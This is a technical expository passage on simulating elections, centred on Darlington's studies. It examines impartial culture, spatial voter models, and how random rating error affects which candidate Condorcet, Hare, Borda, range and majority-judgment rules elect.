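Darlington says his paradox rate of 1 in 38 mimics real elections fairly well. Studies of real elections find occasional paradoxes, but most public elections have far more than 75 voters, and his model produces almost no paradoxes in electorates of 10,000. So if paradoxes occur in large real elections, sampling from a normal distribution is unlikely to be the cause. Darlington cites Tideman and Plassmann's finding that real paradoxes are much more common in small sets of voters, which suggests that sampling does explain some of them.

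### Impartial culture

Under impartial culture, the paradox persists in large electorates. All the candidates are equally popular, so every race has an expected margin of zero and chance decides it, whether there are 75 voters or 75,000. Merrill found a Condorcet winner in only 76% of his five-candidate random societies with 1,000 voters, close to the 74% in Darlington's five-candidate trials with random ratings. The two models are the same, since elsim generates an impartial culture by drawing independent random numbers for each voter and sorting them into a ranking.

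A variant called impartial anonymous culture treats every possible tally as equally likely, instead of every ranking a voter could choose. With three candidates there are six possible rankings, so three voters can fill in their ballots in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle needs one voter each for ABC, BCA and CAB, or for the three reverse rankings. Each set can be assigned to the three voters in six ways, so impartial culture produces a cycle in 12 cases out of 216, or 5.6%. (Pandit and Cutrone's simulation gave 5.54%, and the exact figure can serve as a first check on similar programs.) A tally counts how many voters chose each ranking but not which voters they were, so there are only 56 tallies. Two of them are cycles, which gives a rate of 3.6% under impartial anonymous culture. This variant also makes lopsided elections more common. For example, all three voters agree completely in 11% of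 cases, against 3% under impartial culture.

According to elsim's documentation, impartial culture is unrealistic, but researchers use it because it has some worst-case properties and makes their results comparable. Both versions are still in use. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) ran them alongside two spatial models and electorates built from surveys, and *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) uses both with several spatial models.

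Using only impartial culture would overstate how well Hare performs. In Merrill's random society, Hare elects the Condorcet winner 88% of the time, more often than Borda. Hare does well because a random society has no centrist for the other candidates to squeeze out.

### Evidence that voters behave spatially

The main empirical support for spatial models comes from Tideman and Plassmann's *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections* (2012), which tested twelve models against data from hundreds of real elections. According to Darlington's summary of the results, only the spatial model fitted well. The other eleven fitted poorly, and all assumed that candidates differ in general excellence and that voters disagree only because they make random errors in judging it.

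Darlington explains how to tell the two kinds of model apart with only three candidates, using the correlation between votes for B over A and votes for B over C. If voters differ only through random errors, someone who overrates B is more likely to vote for B in both races, so the correlation is positive. In an impartial culture it is +0.33. If A, B and C instead stand in that order from left to right, nobody ranks B last, so voters who reject B in one race support B in the other. When 40% of voters favour A, 20% favour B and 40% favour C, the correlation is −0.67.

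Tideman and Plassmann took every set of three candidates from each election and tested whether the three seemed to differ on policy. They found the evidence for policy differences overwhelming. Darlington checked that a spatial model produces this sign of policy differences. He generated 1,000 voters and 50 candidates on two issues and calculated the correlation for all of the nearly 59,000 combinations. It was below −0.1 in 4,075 of them, and the lowest was −0.754. If 1,000 voters differed only through random errors, a correlation below −0.1 should occur less than once in a thousand.

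Darlington chose two issues because Tideman and Plassmann recommended spatial models with few dimensions. Their later article, *Which voting rule is most likely to choose the "best" candidate?* (2014), used a spatial model that can generate data with the same statistical structure as real elections. That similarity is good evidence against relying on impartial culture, but much weaker evidence for the details of any particular simulation. A test on three candidates at a time can show that voters see them as differing on policy, but it gives little evidence of how ten candidates would be arranged or whether they would be clustered together.

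Nor does it rule out a mixture. Darlington himself thinks a realistic model should have four parts. A voter's favourability towards a candidate is the sum of:

- a value that falls with distance on the issues
- the candidate's excellence, which is the same for all voters
- a value that depends on the groups to which the voter and the candidate belong, such as their religion or ethnicity
- a random error, which the next section takes up.

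A small difference in excellence between candidates can remove a paradox. In the earlier example, where voters R, S and T produce a cycle among candidates A, B and C, S rates B at 7.76 and A at 7.17. If we add 0.6 to all of A's ratings, S ranks A above B, and A beats both rivals 2–1. Darlington's unpublished simulations also showed that paradoxes become rarer when candidates differ in excellence, and he left the excellence term out of Studies 1 to 10 partly for that reason. Leaving it out is a sensible way to get more trials that can separate minimax from Schulze, but the frequency of paradoxes in his trials then depends partly on that choice.

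Group membership can have the opposite effect, as with the three camps in the park village. A program could simulate such camps by adding 2 points to each voter's rating of their own camp's candidate, 0 to their rating of their second choice and −2 to their rating of their third. If the camps are the same size and the candidates are otherwise equal, each candidate loses a two-way race by two to one, and adding voters does not change this. Darlington describes this term but never simulates it.

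### From distance to ballots

The formula that turns distance into a rating doesn't affect rules that use only rankings. Any formula in which ratings fall with distance gives each voter the same order of candidates, so Hare, Borda, minimax and Schulze elect the same winners. Majority judgment is nearly unaffected, because the voter with the median distance from a candidate also gives the median rating. The winners under range voting and approval voting can change with the formula.

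Suppose a voter is at distances 1, 2.5 and 5 from three candidates, and approves any candidate rated more than three quarters of the way from the voter's lowest rating to the highest. If ratings fall linearly with distance, the cutoff is at a distance of 2, and the voter approves one candidate. If ratings fall with the square of the distance, the cutoff is at √7, or about 2.65, and the voter approves two.

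Some researchers doubt that voters use distance alone. In a directional model, voters prefer the candidate who is more emphatically on their side of an issue. The program multiplies the voter's position by the candidate's on each issue and adds up the products. Suppose an issue runs from −1 to 1 and a voter is at 0.3. In a distance model, the voter prefers a candidate at 0.3 to one at 0.9. In a directional model, the voter prefers the candidate at 0.9, who scores 0.27 against the other's 0.09. Calia and Sivek combined distance and direction with roughly equal weight and added a small random term. (Their printed formula adds the distance to the rating instead of subtracting it, presumably by mistake, since they subtract it in their pure distance model.) A Condorcet winner existed in 99.7% of elections in one version and 87.6% in a second, but they had also changed the scale, the random term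 and the proportion of voters who ranked every candidate, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

The last step produces the ballots, and R, S and T show how much can depend on it. Each cell in the next table lists values for A, B and C in that order.

| Ballot | Voter R | Voter S | Voter T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rating | 7.76, 5.76, 5.88 | 7.17, 7.76, 4.17 | 3.92, 7.17, 7.76 | 18.85, **20.69**, 17.81 |
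| Rating stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 1, 0, 0.06 | 0.84, 1, 0 | 0, 0.85, 1 | 1.84, **1.85**, 1.06 |
| Stretched and rounded to 0–5 | 5, 0, 0 | 4, 5, 0 | 0, 4, 5 | **9**, **9**, 5 |
| Approval, three-quarters cutoff | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | **2**, **2**, 1 |
| Approval of the top two | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | **2**, **2**, **2** |

With exact ratings, B wins range voting comfortably. Stretching each voter's ratings, as elsim does, leaves B barely ahead, because R's mild dislike of B and C now counts as much as T's strong dislike of A. With whole-number ratings from 0 to 5, A and B tie. STAR's runoff would then elect B, because S and T prefer B to A.

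Approval leaves the experimenter the most freedom, because a ranking or a set of ratings doesn't determine how many candidates a voter approves. In 2016 Darlington had a fifth of the voters approve one candidate, a fifth approve two, and so on up to five. In the 2018 paper, Darlington used the three-quarters cutoff. The average voter approved about three of the ten candidates under both schemes. But in the first, the number of approvals didn't depend on the voter's opinions, so a voter with one clear favourite might approve five candidates. Darlington called that scheme arbitrary and said approval might have done better under another. Everyone could instead approve half the candidates. In Weber's random society with ten candidates, this gives approval an effectiveness of 83%, compared with about 51% for plurality.

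A rule's formal properties can change when voters leave candidates off their ballots. Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and every ballot is complete. Calia and Sivek tested it, among other rules, with voters who left out any candidate more than twice as far away as their favourite. With four candidates, two issues and 10,000 voters, it elected the Condorcet winner only 90% of the time. The result also depends on how the program scores unlisted candidates. Calia and Sivek gave them no Borda points, and gave the last candidate a voter listed one point instead of the usual zero.

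## Hiding the winner by adding error to the ratings

Voters misjudge candidates because they pay little attention or because candidates present themselves differently to different audiences. An error test imitates these misjudgements with random errors. The program generates an election with 75 voters, ten candidates and a Condorcet winner. It then adds a separate error to each of the 750 ratings and reruns the head-to-head races. The errors are drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. If any candidate wins every race after the errors are added, the program discards the election. Otherwise, it keeps the election and checks which rules find the original winner.

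Darlington uses the random numbers to represent carelessness and misinformation, which he suspects are the most common cause of paradoxes in real elections, though he has no evidence on the question. But his error term also covers some real preferences. One of his examples is a voter who would like to have a next-door neighbour in office. That voter isn't mistaken about anything. If the random numbers stand for preferences like this, the rightful winner is whoever wins after the program adds them, so the test has the right target only if the random numbers stand for mistakes.

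### How error changes one vote

Suppose a voter's true rating of A is higher than their true rating of B by *g*. The ballot still ranks A above B unless the error in B's rating exceeds the error in A's by more than *g*. The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, with a standard deviation of σ√2, so

$$P(\text{ballot ranks A above B}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

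where Φ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If we count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the voter's expected contribution to A's margin is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) - 1 = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{g}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where erf is the error function, which most programming languages include. With σ = 1, the formulas give these values:

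| True gap between A and B | Chance that the ballot ranks them correctly | Expected contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.97 |

When ratings contain error, a nearly indifferent voter is almost equally likely to vote for either candidate, while a voter with a strong preference almost always votes for the candidate they prefer. Weak preferences therefore count for less on average than strong ones in a head-to-head race, whereas without error every preference counts as one vote.

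With error added, the formula for ratings therefore affects even rules that use only rankings. Voter R rates C at 5.88 and B at 5.76, a gap of 0.12, so with σ = 1 R's ballot ranks B above C about 47% of the time. If ratings fell with the square of the distance, the gap would be 1 and this would happen only 24% of the time.

### How error can elect a different candidate

Suppose 51% of a very large electorate prefer A to B by 0.2 points, and 49% prefer B to A by 2 points. Without error, A wins 51–49. With σ = 1, the votes are:

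| Group | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| 51% who prefer A by 0.2 | 28.4% | 22.6% |
| 49% who prefer B by 2 | 3.9% | 45.1% |
| Total | 32.2% | 67.8% |

B wins by about 36 points because nearly half of A's supporters vote for the wrong candidate, while very few of B's do. An error as small as σ = 0.07 is enough to reverse the result.

Adding more voters doesn't help, because the shift is systematic. A cleverer rule can't recover A from the rankings either, because an electorate in which 68% of voters truly prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake, would produce the same ballots.

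B also has the higher average rating, by 0.88 points, which explains why large errors favor it. When *g* is small compared with σ, erf(*g*/2σ) is close to *g*/(σ√π), so a voter's expected contribution is roughly proportional to the strength of the preference. (The approximation is within about 8% for gaps up to σ.) The sum of these contributions is then roughly proportional to the difference between the candidates' total ratings. As the errors grow from tiny to large, a large electorate therefore goes from electing the majority's choice to electing the candidate with the highest total rating.

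*Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* (2018) also models noisy voters, whose chance of supporting a candidate rises linearly with the difference in utility, as it does here when errors are large. When two candidates compete for these voters, the winning position is the mean opinion if utility falls with the square of the distance, and the median opinion if it falls with the distance itself. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) instead uses an exponential formula for the votes and derives a bound linking them to the difference in total utility between two candidates.

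The same reversal can happen in a spatial model if the cloud of voters is not round. In the earlier example with three voters in a row, P beat Q 2–1 but Q had the higher mean rating. If we put thousands of voters at each of those three points and add error to their ratings, P still wins with σ = 1 or σ = 2, but Q wins when σ is above about 2.4.

### Round electorates

In a round normal cloud, error cannot reverse a two-candidate result if the electorate is large enough. The mirror-image argument still works, because the expected contributions of two paired voters are −erf(*g*/2σ) and +erf(*g*/2σ), which cancel for any σ. The voters left over all prefer P, the candidate nearer the centre, and each contributes a positive amount, so P's expected margin is still positive. The majorities therefore still rank the candidates by closeness to the centre.

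But the margin is smaller. With P at (0.5, 0), Q at (0, 1) and a random sample of 75 voters, as before, numerical integration gives:

| | No error | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P's expected share of the vote | 63% | 56% |
| P's expected margin among 75 voters | 20 votes | 8 or 9 votes |
| Chance that Q wins | About 1% | About 16% |

In a sample of 10,000 voters with σ = 1, P's expected margin is about 1,100 votes with a standard deviation of 100, so Q has no realistic chance of winning. With σ = 10, P's expected share is only 50.6%, and it would take a sample of about 37,000 voters to make P as likely to beat Q as it is with 75 voters and no error. Independent errors can therefore hide a winner in a round electorate only if the electorate is small or the errors are huge compared with the differences between candidates.

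*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* simulates 100,001 voters who misjudge where each candidate stands on a left–right line one unit long. The voters' positions follow survey data from the American states, so the distributions are lumpy and often lopsided. In three-candidate elections, adding the error hardly changes the Condorcet winner's average distance from the median voter, which goes from 0.118 to 0.119 in Alaska and stays at 0.158 in Michigan. Error affects the comparison between Condorcet methods and instant runoff less than shortened ballots or abstention do. Its effect is largest in places with lopsided distributions, especially the District of Columbia.

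### When error helps a rule

Error can also make a rule more likely to elect the original Condorcet winner. In the earlier example with candidates at −0.4, 0 and 0.4 on a line, Hare eliminates the middle candidate, who is the Condorcet winner but has only 16% of the first choices. With σ = 1, that share rises to about a third. With σ = 2, the middle candidate has slightly more first choices than either rival, so in a large enough electorate Hare elects the Condorcet winner.

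The outer candidates leave the middle one with few first choices only if voters know exactly who is nearest. When voters are unsure, many who would have picked an outer candidate pick the middle one instead, while others switch the opposite way. This exchange favours the middle candidate, who had the fewest first choices to lose.

As σ grows, any spatial electorate turns into a random society, because the ratings become almost pure noise. In Merrill's tables, Hare's Condorcet efficiency was 38% with two uncorrelated issues and bunched candidates, but 88% in a random society. Error should therefore raise Hare's efficiency when candidates are bunched together, provided the target is the Condorcet winner of the ballots as cast. With four uncorrelated issues and candidates as spread out as the voters, Hare starts at 97%, so a large error should lower its efficiency. The effect of error on efficiency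 therefore depends on which Condorcet winner is the target and how far apart the candidates are.

### Darlington's error studies

Three of Darlington's eleven studies in 2016 used rating error, and all three kept only elections that ended in a paradox.

| Study | Voters | Candidates | Trials | Rivals to minimax-T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75, 175 or 275 | 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 25,000 for each combination | Schulze, Copeland, SSMD, SSSMD, Coombs, Hare, plurality, approval |
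| 2 | 75 | 10 | 100,000 | The same eight |
| 6 | 75 | 4 | 100,000 | Kemeny |

Study 6 had only four candidates because the computing time for Kemeny increases very quickly with the number of candidates.

For Study 1, Darlington reports only that the numbers of voters and candidates seemed to matter little and that minimax-T2 won every comparison. He counts 108 comparisons (twelve combinations times nine rivals), but his overview lists eight rivals for this study, which would make 96.

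His raw counts for the other two studies give these results:

| Rule | Elections in which it found the original winner | As a percentage of minimax-T2's successes |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 2, ten candidates** | | |
| Minimax-T2 | 34.3% | 100 |
| Coombs | 30.7% | 89.6 |
| Schulze | 30.7% | 89.5 |
| SSSMD | 26.0% | 75.8 |
| SSMD | 25.9% | 75.6 |
| Hare | 23.6% | 68.9 |
| Plurality | 16.4% | 47.8 |
| Approval | 10.0% | 29.1 |
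| Copeland | 5.6% | 16.4 |
| **Study 6, four candidates** | | |
| Minimax-T2 | 29.4% | 100 |
| Kemeny | 20.2% | 68.8 |

Ties explain most of Copeland's poor result and part of Kemeny's.

Coombs and Schulze have almost the same success rate, but they often succeed in different elections. Schulze usually elects the same candidate as minimax-T2, while Coombs often doesn't. Coombs found the original winner in 14,185 elections in which minimax-T2 failed, and failed in 17,757 in which minimax-T2 succeeded. When minimax-T2 was wrong, Coombs was right 22% of the time, about twice as often as a random pick from the other nine candidates. So the ballots contain information about the hidden winner that minimax-T2 doesn't use. That isn't surprising, because minimax-T2 normally decides by each candidate's worst loss, and the 750 errors are independent, so other comparisons could help to average them out.

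Borda's method averages over all the comparisons, but Darlington did not include it in his error studies. Laslier (2010), in *In Silico Voting Experiments*, tested it on a different kind of error. His voters all share one true ranking of the candidates and make mistakes when they compare them in pairs. The chance that a voter compares two candidates correctly is

$$p = \frac{e^{\alpha+\beta(d-1)}}{1+e^{\alpha+\beta(d-1)}}$$

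where *d* is the number of places between them in the true ranking. (Laslier calls this the probability of a mistake, but it is the probability of being right.) With α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, voters are right 60% of the time about neighbours in the ranking and 87% of the time about the best and the fifth-best candidates.

| Voters | Candidates | Average true rank of the Borda winner | Average true rank of the Copeland winner |
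|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.27 | 2.05 |
| 11 | 5 | 1.12 | 1.73 |
| 11 | 15 | 1.10 | 2.35 |

An average of 1 would mean that the rule always elected the best candidate. Borda does well because the best candidate's comparisons with distant rivals are mostly correct, and Borda counts them all. Copeland counts only who won each race, so a few mistakes in comparing the best candidate with the runner-up can make the best candidate lose that race.

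These results may not carry over to Darlington's model, because Laslier's voters disagree only because they make mistakes, while voters in a spatial model also want different things. Laslier also did not test minimax. But his results suggest that Darlington left out a serious rival, Borda.

### The size of the error in Darlington's trials

Darlington gives no value of σ for any of his error studies. He writes that he added errors to the ratings "until a sample which had not displayed a paradox later displayed one". This could mean two things.

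In one reading, the program keeps adding new errors to the same election until a paradox appears, so the errors accumulate. After 16 rounds of errors with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total error has a standard deviation of 1. An election with a clear winner needs more rounds than one with a narrow winner, so its ratings end up with larger errors.

In the other reading, the program adds errors only once and moves on to a new election if there is no paradox. Then σ is the same for every election, but the study keeps only elections in which the winner was already weak or the random errors happened to hurt the winner.

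The errors in the trials Darlington kept did more damage than errors added by the same procedure usually do. Darlington notes that larger errors make a paradox more likely. The selection is probably also stronger in larger electorates, where added error is less likely to reverse a majority. Study 1 therefore doesn't show that error of a fixed size affects electorates of 75 and 275 voters equally.

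The argument for minimax assumes a small disturbance. Minimax-T2 found the original winner in 34% of elections in Study 2 and 29% in Study 6, where drawing lots among four candidates would succeed in 25%. Those are its lowest success rates in any study for which he gives counts. Disturbances this damaging are hard to call small, though a different σ might have produced very different results.

Keeping only the paradoxes also removes the elections in which error replaced one Condorcet winner with another. Laslier's simulations show how common this can be. He estimated the chance that a Condorcet winner exists and the chance that the winner is the truly best candidate, and the difference between the two is the chance of a wrong Condorcet winner:

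| Voters | Candidates | The best candidate is the Condorcet winner | Another candidate is the Condorcet winner | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 52% | 23% | 26% |
| 11 | 5 | 69% | 18% | 12% |
| 11 | 15 | 67% | 20% | 14% |

With 11 voters, error produced a wrong Condorcet winner more often than a paradox. Leaving out the elections with a wrong winner does not distort a comparison among Condorcet-consistent rules, because they all elect the same wrong candidate. But it can distort a comparison with Coombs, Hare or Borda, any of which might have elected the right candidate. The method also leaves out the many elections in which the original winner still wins every two-way race, where Hare can fail but Condorcet-consistent rules cannot.

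A clearer design would fix σ in advance, add the errors once and keep every election. The program would report how often the original Condorcet winner remained the winner, how often another candidate replaced it and how often there was none. Repeating this for several values of σ would show whether one rule performs better at every value or only when the errors are large.

### Choosing the size

A value of σ means little by itself, because its effect depends on how far apart the ratings are. One remedy is to report how much the error changes the ballots. In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, voters see each candidate up to 0.14 away from the true position, in either direction, with every distance equally likely. The paper states that there is "no empirical justification" for 0.14. The value was meant to let a voter mistake a somewhat conservative candidate for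 a centrist or a conservative, but not for a liberal. This error changed about 35% of ballots with three candidates and 55% with four.

The share of changed ballots has a drawback, though. It rises with the number of candidates even if voters judge each pair just as well, because a longer ranking has more places to go wrong. The share of pairs in the wrong order is easier to compare. In Darlington's usual model, with two issues and candidates as spread out as voters, it is roughly:

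| σ | Pairs of candidates that a typical ballot reverses |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 38% |
| Very large | 50% |

These figures are based on a normal approximation to the gaps between a voter's ratings, with a standard deviation of 1.16. With ten candidates there are 45 pairs, so error with σ = 1 reverses about 13 of them on each ballot. A study of mild misperception should probably use a much smaller σ.

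Experiments with the Mallows model have a similar problem. The model starts from one central ranking and makes a voter's ranking less likely the more pairs it reverses. A dispersion parameter φ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the probability falls. With φ = 0.5, voters reverse an average of 30% of the pairs when there are three candidates, but only 16% when there are ten. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) warns that if an experiment keeps φ fixed and adds candidates, it is unclear whether a trend comes from the extra candidates or from the greater agreement among voters. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) describes how to avoid this by choosing φ separately for each number of candidates, so that the expected share of reversed pairs stays the same.

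Independent rating error doesn't have this problem. The chance that a voter reverses A and B depends only on σ and the gap between the two candidates' ratings, so adding a candidate C doesn't change it. A study like Darlington's Study 1 could therefore fairly compare elections with five candidates to elections with twenty, if it used the same σ throughout and did not select its elections by outcome.

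Darlington doesn't estimate how large voters' misjudgements really are, and the 0.14 is a guess. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, added random noise to data from political elections and Formula 1 seasons and found that many winners were not robust to it. So the size of the error probably matters in real contests as well as simulated ones, and a simulation that tries only one value can't show how much it matters.

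### Choosing the shape

Adding error to a rating is different from adding it to a candidate's position. Suppose a voter on a line stands exactly where A does, and B is 0.1 away. If the program adds an error of up to 0.14 in either direction to each rating, the ballot ranks A first 79% of the time. If it shifts each candidate's position by up to 0.14 instead, this falls to 63%, because any shift moves A away from the voter, while some shifts move B closer. Error in positions therefore weakens the preferences of voters who are very close to a candidate, and it should hurt rules that depend on first choices more than rules that compare all the candidates.

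In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, adding error to positions in three-candidate elections moved the average plurality winner farther from the median voter. The distance rose from 0.162 to 0.177 in California and from 0.205 to 0.220 in South Carolina. The Borda winner moved closer in both states.

Laslier's formula makes mistakes more likely between candidates who are close in the true ranking. Rating error has the same effect without a special formula, since close candidates have similar ratings. In his model, voters judge each pair separately, so a voter can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is why he could not test plurality, which needs a first choice. With rating error, however, every voter still has a consistent ranking.

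Darlington's errors are independent across voters and candidates, which is convenient but not very realistic. A voter who is wrong about a party's policies will probably be wrong about both of its candidates in the same direction. If the errors in a voter's ratings of A and B have a correlation of ρ, the chance of a correct ranking becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

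If a voter's true ratings of two candidates differ by 1 and the errors have σ = 1, the chance that the voter ranks the two in the right order rises from 76% with independent errors to 84% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If a voter overrates all the candidates by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change.

Errors that many voters share are more likely to hide the winner, because they don't cancel out in a large electorate as independent errors do. Darlington includes deliberate deception among the things his error term represents, but a successful deceiver usually misleads many voters in the same direction. In the earlier example, with P at (0.5, 0), Q at (0, 1) and σ = 1, Q draws level with P if every voter also overrates Q by a little more than 0.2 points. Any larger shared error makes Q the winner, however many people vote. A simulation could include shared errors as well as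 independent ones by drawing one extra random number for each candidate and adding it to every voter's rating of that candidate. This term works like Darlington's excellence term, except that the target must exclude it.

Independent errors can also favour one candidate when voters' ballots differ in how easily an error spoils them. Blom, Conway and colleagues tested this in *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020), using real ballots from the Australian Senate elections of 2016 and 2019. The Senate uses a multi-winner version of Hare, and voters can number parties "above the line" or individual candidates "below the line". Their program changed digits on the ballots at random, as if a scanner had misread them, and ran 1,000 counts for each error rate.

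At error rates of up to 1% per digit, the result changed in only one of the sixteen contests, Tasmania in 2016. Nick McKim of the Greens had won the last seat there by 141 votes over Kate McCulloch of One Nation. In the simulations, the seat switched to McCulloch at an error rate of about 0.5%, and she won it consistently at 1%.

A vote below the line was valid only if it had each of the numbers 1 to 6 exactly once, while a vote above the line needed only a single 1. Random errors therefore spoiled far more votes below the line. About 30% of the ballots that favoured McKim over McCulloch were below the line, compared with 19% of those that favoured McCulloch. When Blom and colleagues changed the rules so that a vote below the line also needed only a single 1, McKim kept the seat in most of the simulated counts.

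## How rating-based rules fare when ratings are noisy

Darlington's three 2016 error studies left out range voting, majority judgment and STAR. These rules use ratings, so error should affect them differently from rules that use only rankings. The effect depends on whether a rule takes a mean, a median or a majority.

### Means, medians and majorities

Suppose *n* voters rate a candidate, and each rating contains an independent error with a standard deviation of σ. Positive and negative errors largely cancel in the average, so the error in the mean has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. With σ = 1, that is 0.12 for 75 voters and 0.01 for 10,000.

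In a very large electorate, range voting therefore elects the same candidate whatever σ is, as long as the errors don't push ratings past the top or bottom of the scale. Under majority rule, the winner may change with σ. In the earlier example, a narrow majority slightly preferred A and a large minority strongly preferred B, and a tiny error was enough to give B the majority vote. Range voting elects B with or without error, which is the right result if the target is the candidate with the highest mean rating, but not if it is the error-free Condorcet winner, A.

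In a smaller electorate, precision matters too. If ratings are roughly normal, the standard error of their median is √(π/2), or about 1.25, times that of their mean. Take the earlier pair of candidates, P at (0.5, 0) and Q at (0, 1), with P nearer the centre of a round electorate. Normal approximations give these chances that a random sample of 75 voters elects Q:

| Rule | No error | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
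| Higher mean rating | About 0.5% | About 12% |
| Majority vote | About 1% | About 16% |
| Higher median rating | About 4% | About 18% |

Majority rule does better than the median because it compares each voter's ratings of the two candidates. A voter far from both rates both low. If the sample includes many such voters, both medians drop, and not always by the same amount. In a majority vote, each of those voters still supports the nearer candidate. The mean has the same advantage, because the difference between the candidates' mean ratings equals the mean difference between each voter's two ratings.

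Independent error weakens the link between a voter's two ratings, so the median loses less accuracy by ignoring that link. As σ becomes very large, the median and the majority vote approach the same accuracy, and each needs about 57% more voters to match the mean.

Darlington gives an extreme example of how electing the candidate with the highest median rating can go against most voters' preferences. Of 99 voters rating candidates from 1 to 6, 49 give A a 2 and B a 1, another 49 give A a 6 and B a 5, and the last gives A a 3 and B a 4. The medians are 3 for A and 4 for B, so majority judgment elects B, although only one voter prefers B. Range voting elects A, with a mean of 3.99 to B's 3.01.

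The mean loses its advantage if a few errors are huge. With 75 voters, P's expected lead over Q in mean rating is only 0.22. If two voters leave P blank by mistake and the program scores a blank as 0, the lead disappears. The same two blanks would hardly move P's median, and they would reduce P's majority margin, about 20 votes without error, by at most four.

### Short scales and stretched ballots

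Real ballots offer a limited number of grades. Rounding a rating to the nearest whole number adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29. If the rating already has an error of σ = 1, the total error rises only to 1.04, so rounding does little harm to range voting.

Rounding hurts majority rule more, because a voter who gives two candidates the same grade no longer expresses a preference between them. In Darlington's usual model with whole-number ratings, a voter rates both candidates the same in roughly a third of pairs when there is no error, and in about a fifth when σ = 1.

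Many simulations also stretch each ballot so that the voter's favourite gets the top score and their least favourite gets the bottom one. Take two voters who make the same errors of +1.1, −0.5 and −0.2 in rating three candidates:

| | True ratings | Perceived ratings | True ratings stretched to 0–5 | Perceived ratings stretched to 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent voter | 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 | 8.1, 6.6, 7.0 | 0, 2.5, 5 | 5, 0, 1.3 |
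| Opinionated voter | 3, 6, 9 | 4.1, 5.5, 8.8 | 0, 2.5, 5 | 0, 1.5, 5 |

Stretching multiplies the indifferent first voter's errors by 3.3 and the second voter's by 1.06. It therefore gives extra weight to the errors of the voters who care least, which would otherwise count no more than anyone else's.

### Darlington's comparisons

Range voting came first in Darlington's 2018 study of 13 rules, which did not include STAR. Every voter in the study knew their exact distance from every candidate. Majority judgment used the same ratings but finished eighth, losing to Borda by 22,320 trials to 10,253.

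Darlington did not repeat the study with rating error. The calculation for P and Q suggests that error would reduce range voting's advantage without removing it. Without error, the majority vote fails about twice as often as the higher mean, and with σ = 1 it fails about a third more often.

In another test, Darlington compared majority judgment with majority rule in two-candidate elections, again with exact ratings. He used a single set of 10,000 voters and drew 100,000 pairs of candidates. The two rules disagreed on only 1,128 pairs. Majority rule chose the more central candidate in 840 of them and majority judgment in 288.

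Darlington's explanation is that many voters' preferences don't affect the medians. If a voter rates both candidates above both medians, or both below them, swapping the two ratings moves neither median. On average, 40% of voters were in one of these positions. The proportion reached 99% when the candidates were very close together, and majority judgment made more mistakes as the proportion rose.

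*Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (Darlington, 2017) tested smaller electorates. Voters were a random sample from a normal distribution on a single issue, with candidate A at the centre and candidate B between 0.1 and 0.5 away. Five distances and three electorate sizes (15, 55 and 95 voters) made 15 combinations, each run for 10,000 trials. Majority rule elected A more often than the median did in all 15.

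| Voters | B's position | Only majority rule elected A | Only the median elected A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.1 | 2,106 | 1,716 |
| 95 | 0.5 | 1,532 | 94 |

Majority rule's lead in accuracy ranged from about 4 to 14 percentage points. The voters were a random sample, but each rated the candidates without error, so these results show the effect of chance in who voted, not of misperception.

Darlington's *In Elections, Irrelevant Alternatives Provide Relevant Data* (2017) includes rating error and gives its size, σ = 1. It tests whether votes about losing candidates help in choosing between the leading two. Each trial had 100 voters and 5, 10 or 20 candidates on two issues. Majority judgment picked two finalists, and the program kept the trial only if both beat every non-finalist head to head and there were no ties. It ran until it had a million trials for each combination of conditions.

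Darlington then compared several ways of choosing the more central of two finalists, including majority judgment and a majority vote between them. Another, which he called quasi-Borda, ignored that vote and chose the finalist with the larger average margin over the losers. The table gives the percentage of disagreements in which the rule named first was right, for 5, 10 and 20 candidates.

| Ratings | Majority vote against majority judgment | Quasi-Borda against majority vote |
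|---|---|---|
| Exact | 80, 83, 84 | 27, 44, 60 |
| Rounded to whole numbers | 71, 68, 64 | 15, 23, 32 |
| With error | 57, 56, 55 | 52, 58, 59 |
| With error, then rounded | 59, 57, 55 | 52, 57, 58 |

Error removes most of majority rule's advantage over majority judgment, as we would expect from the calculation for P and Q. Rounding reduces the advantage when ratings are exact but makes little difference once they contain error.

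Error also makes quasi-Borda better than the majority vote in every column. A voter's comparisons of each finalist with the losers show roughly how highly the voter rates that finalist, and this information becomes more useful when the direct comparison between finalists is unreliable. In Laslier's simulations, Borda also performed well despite mistaken comparisons.

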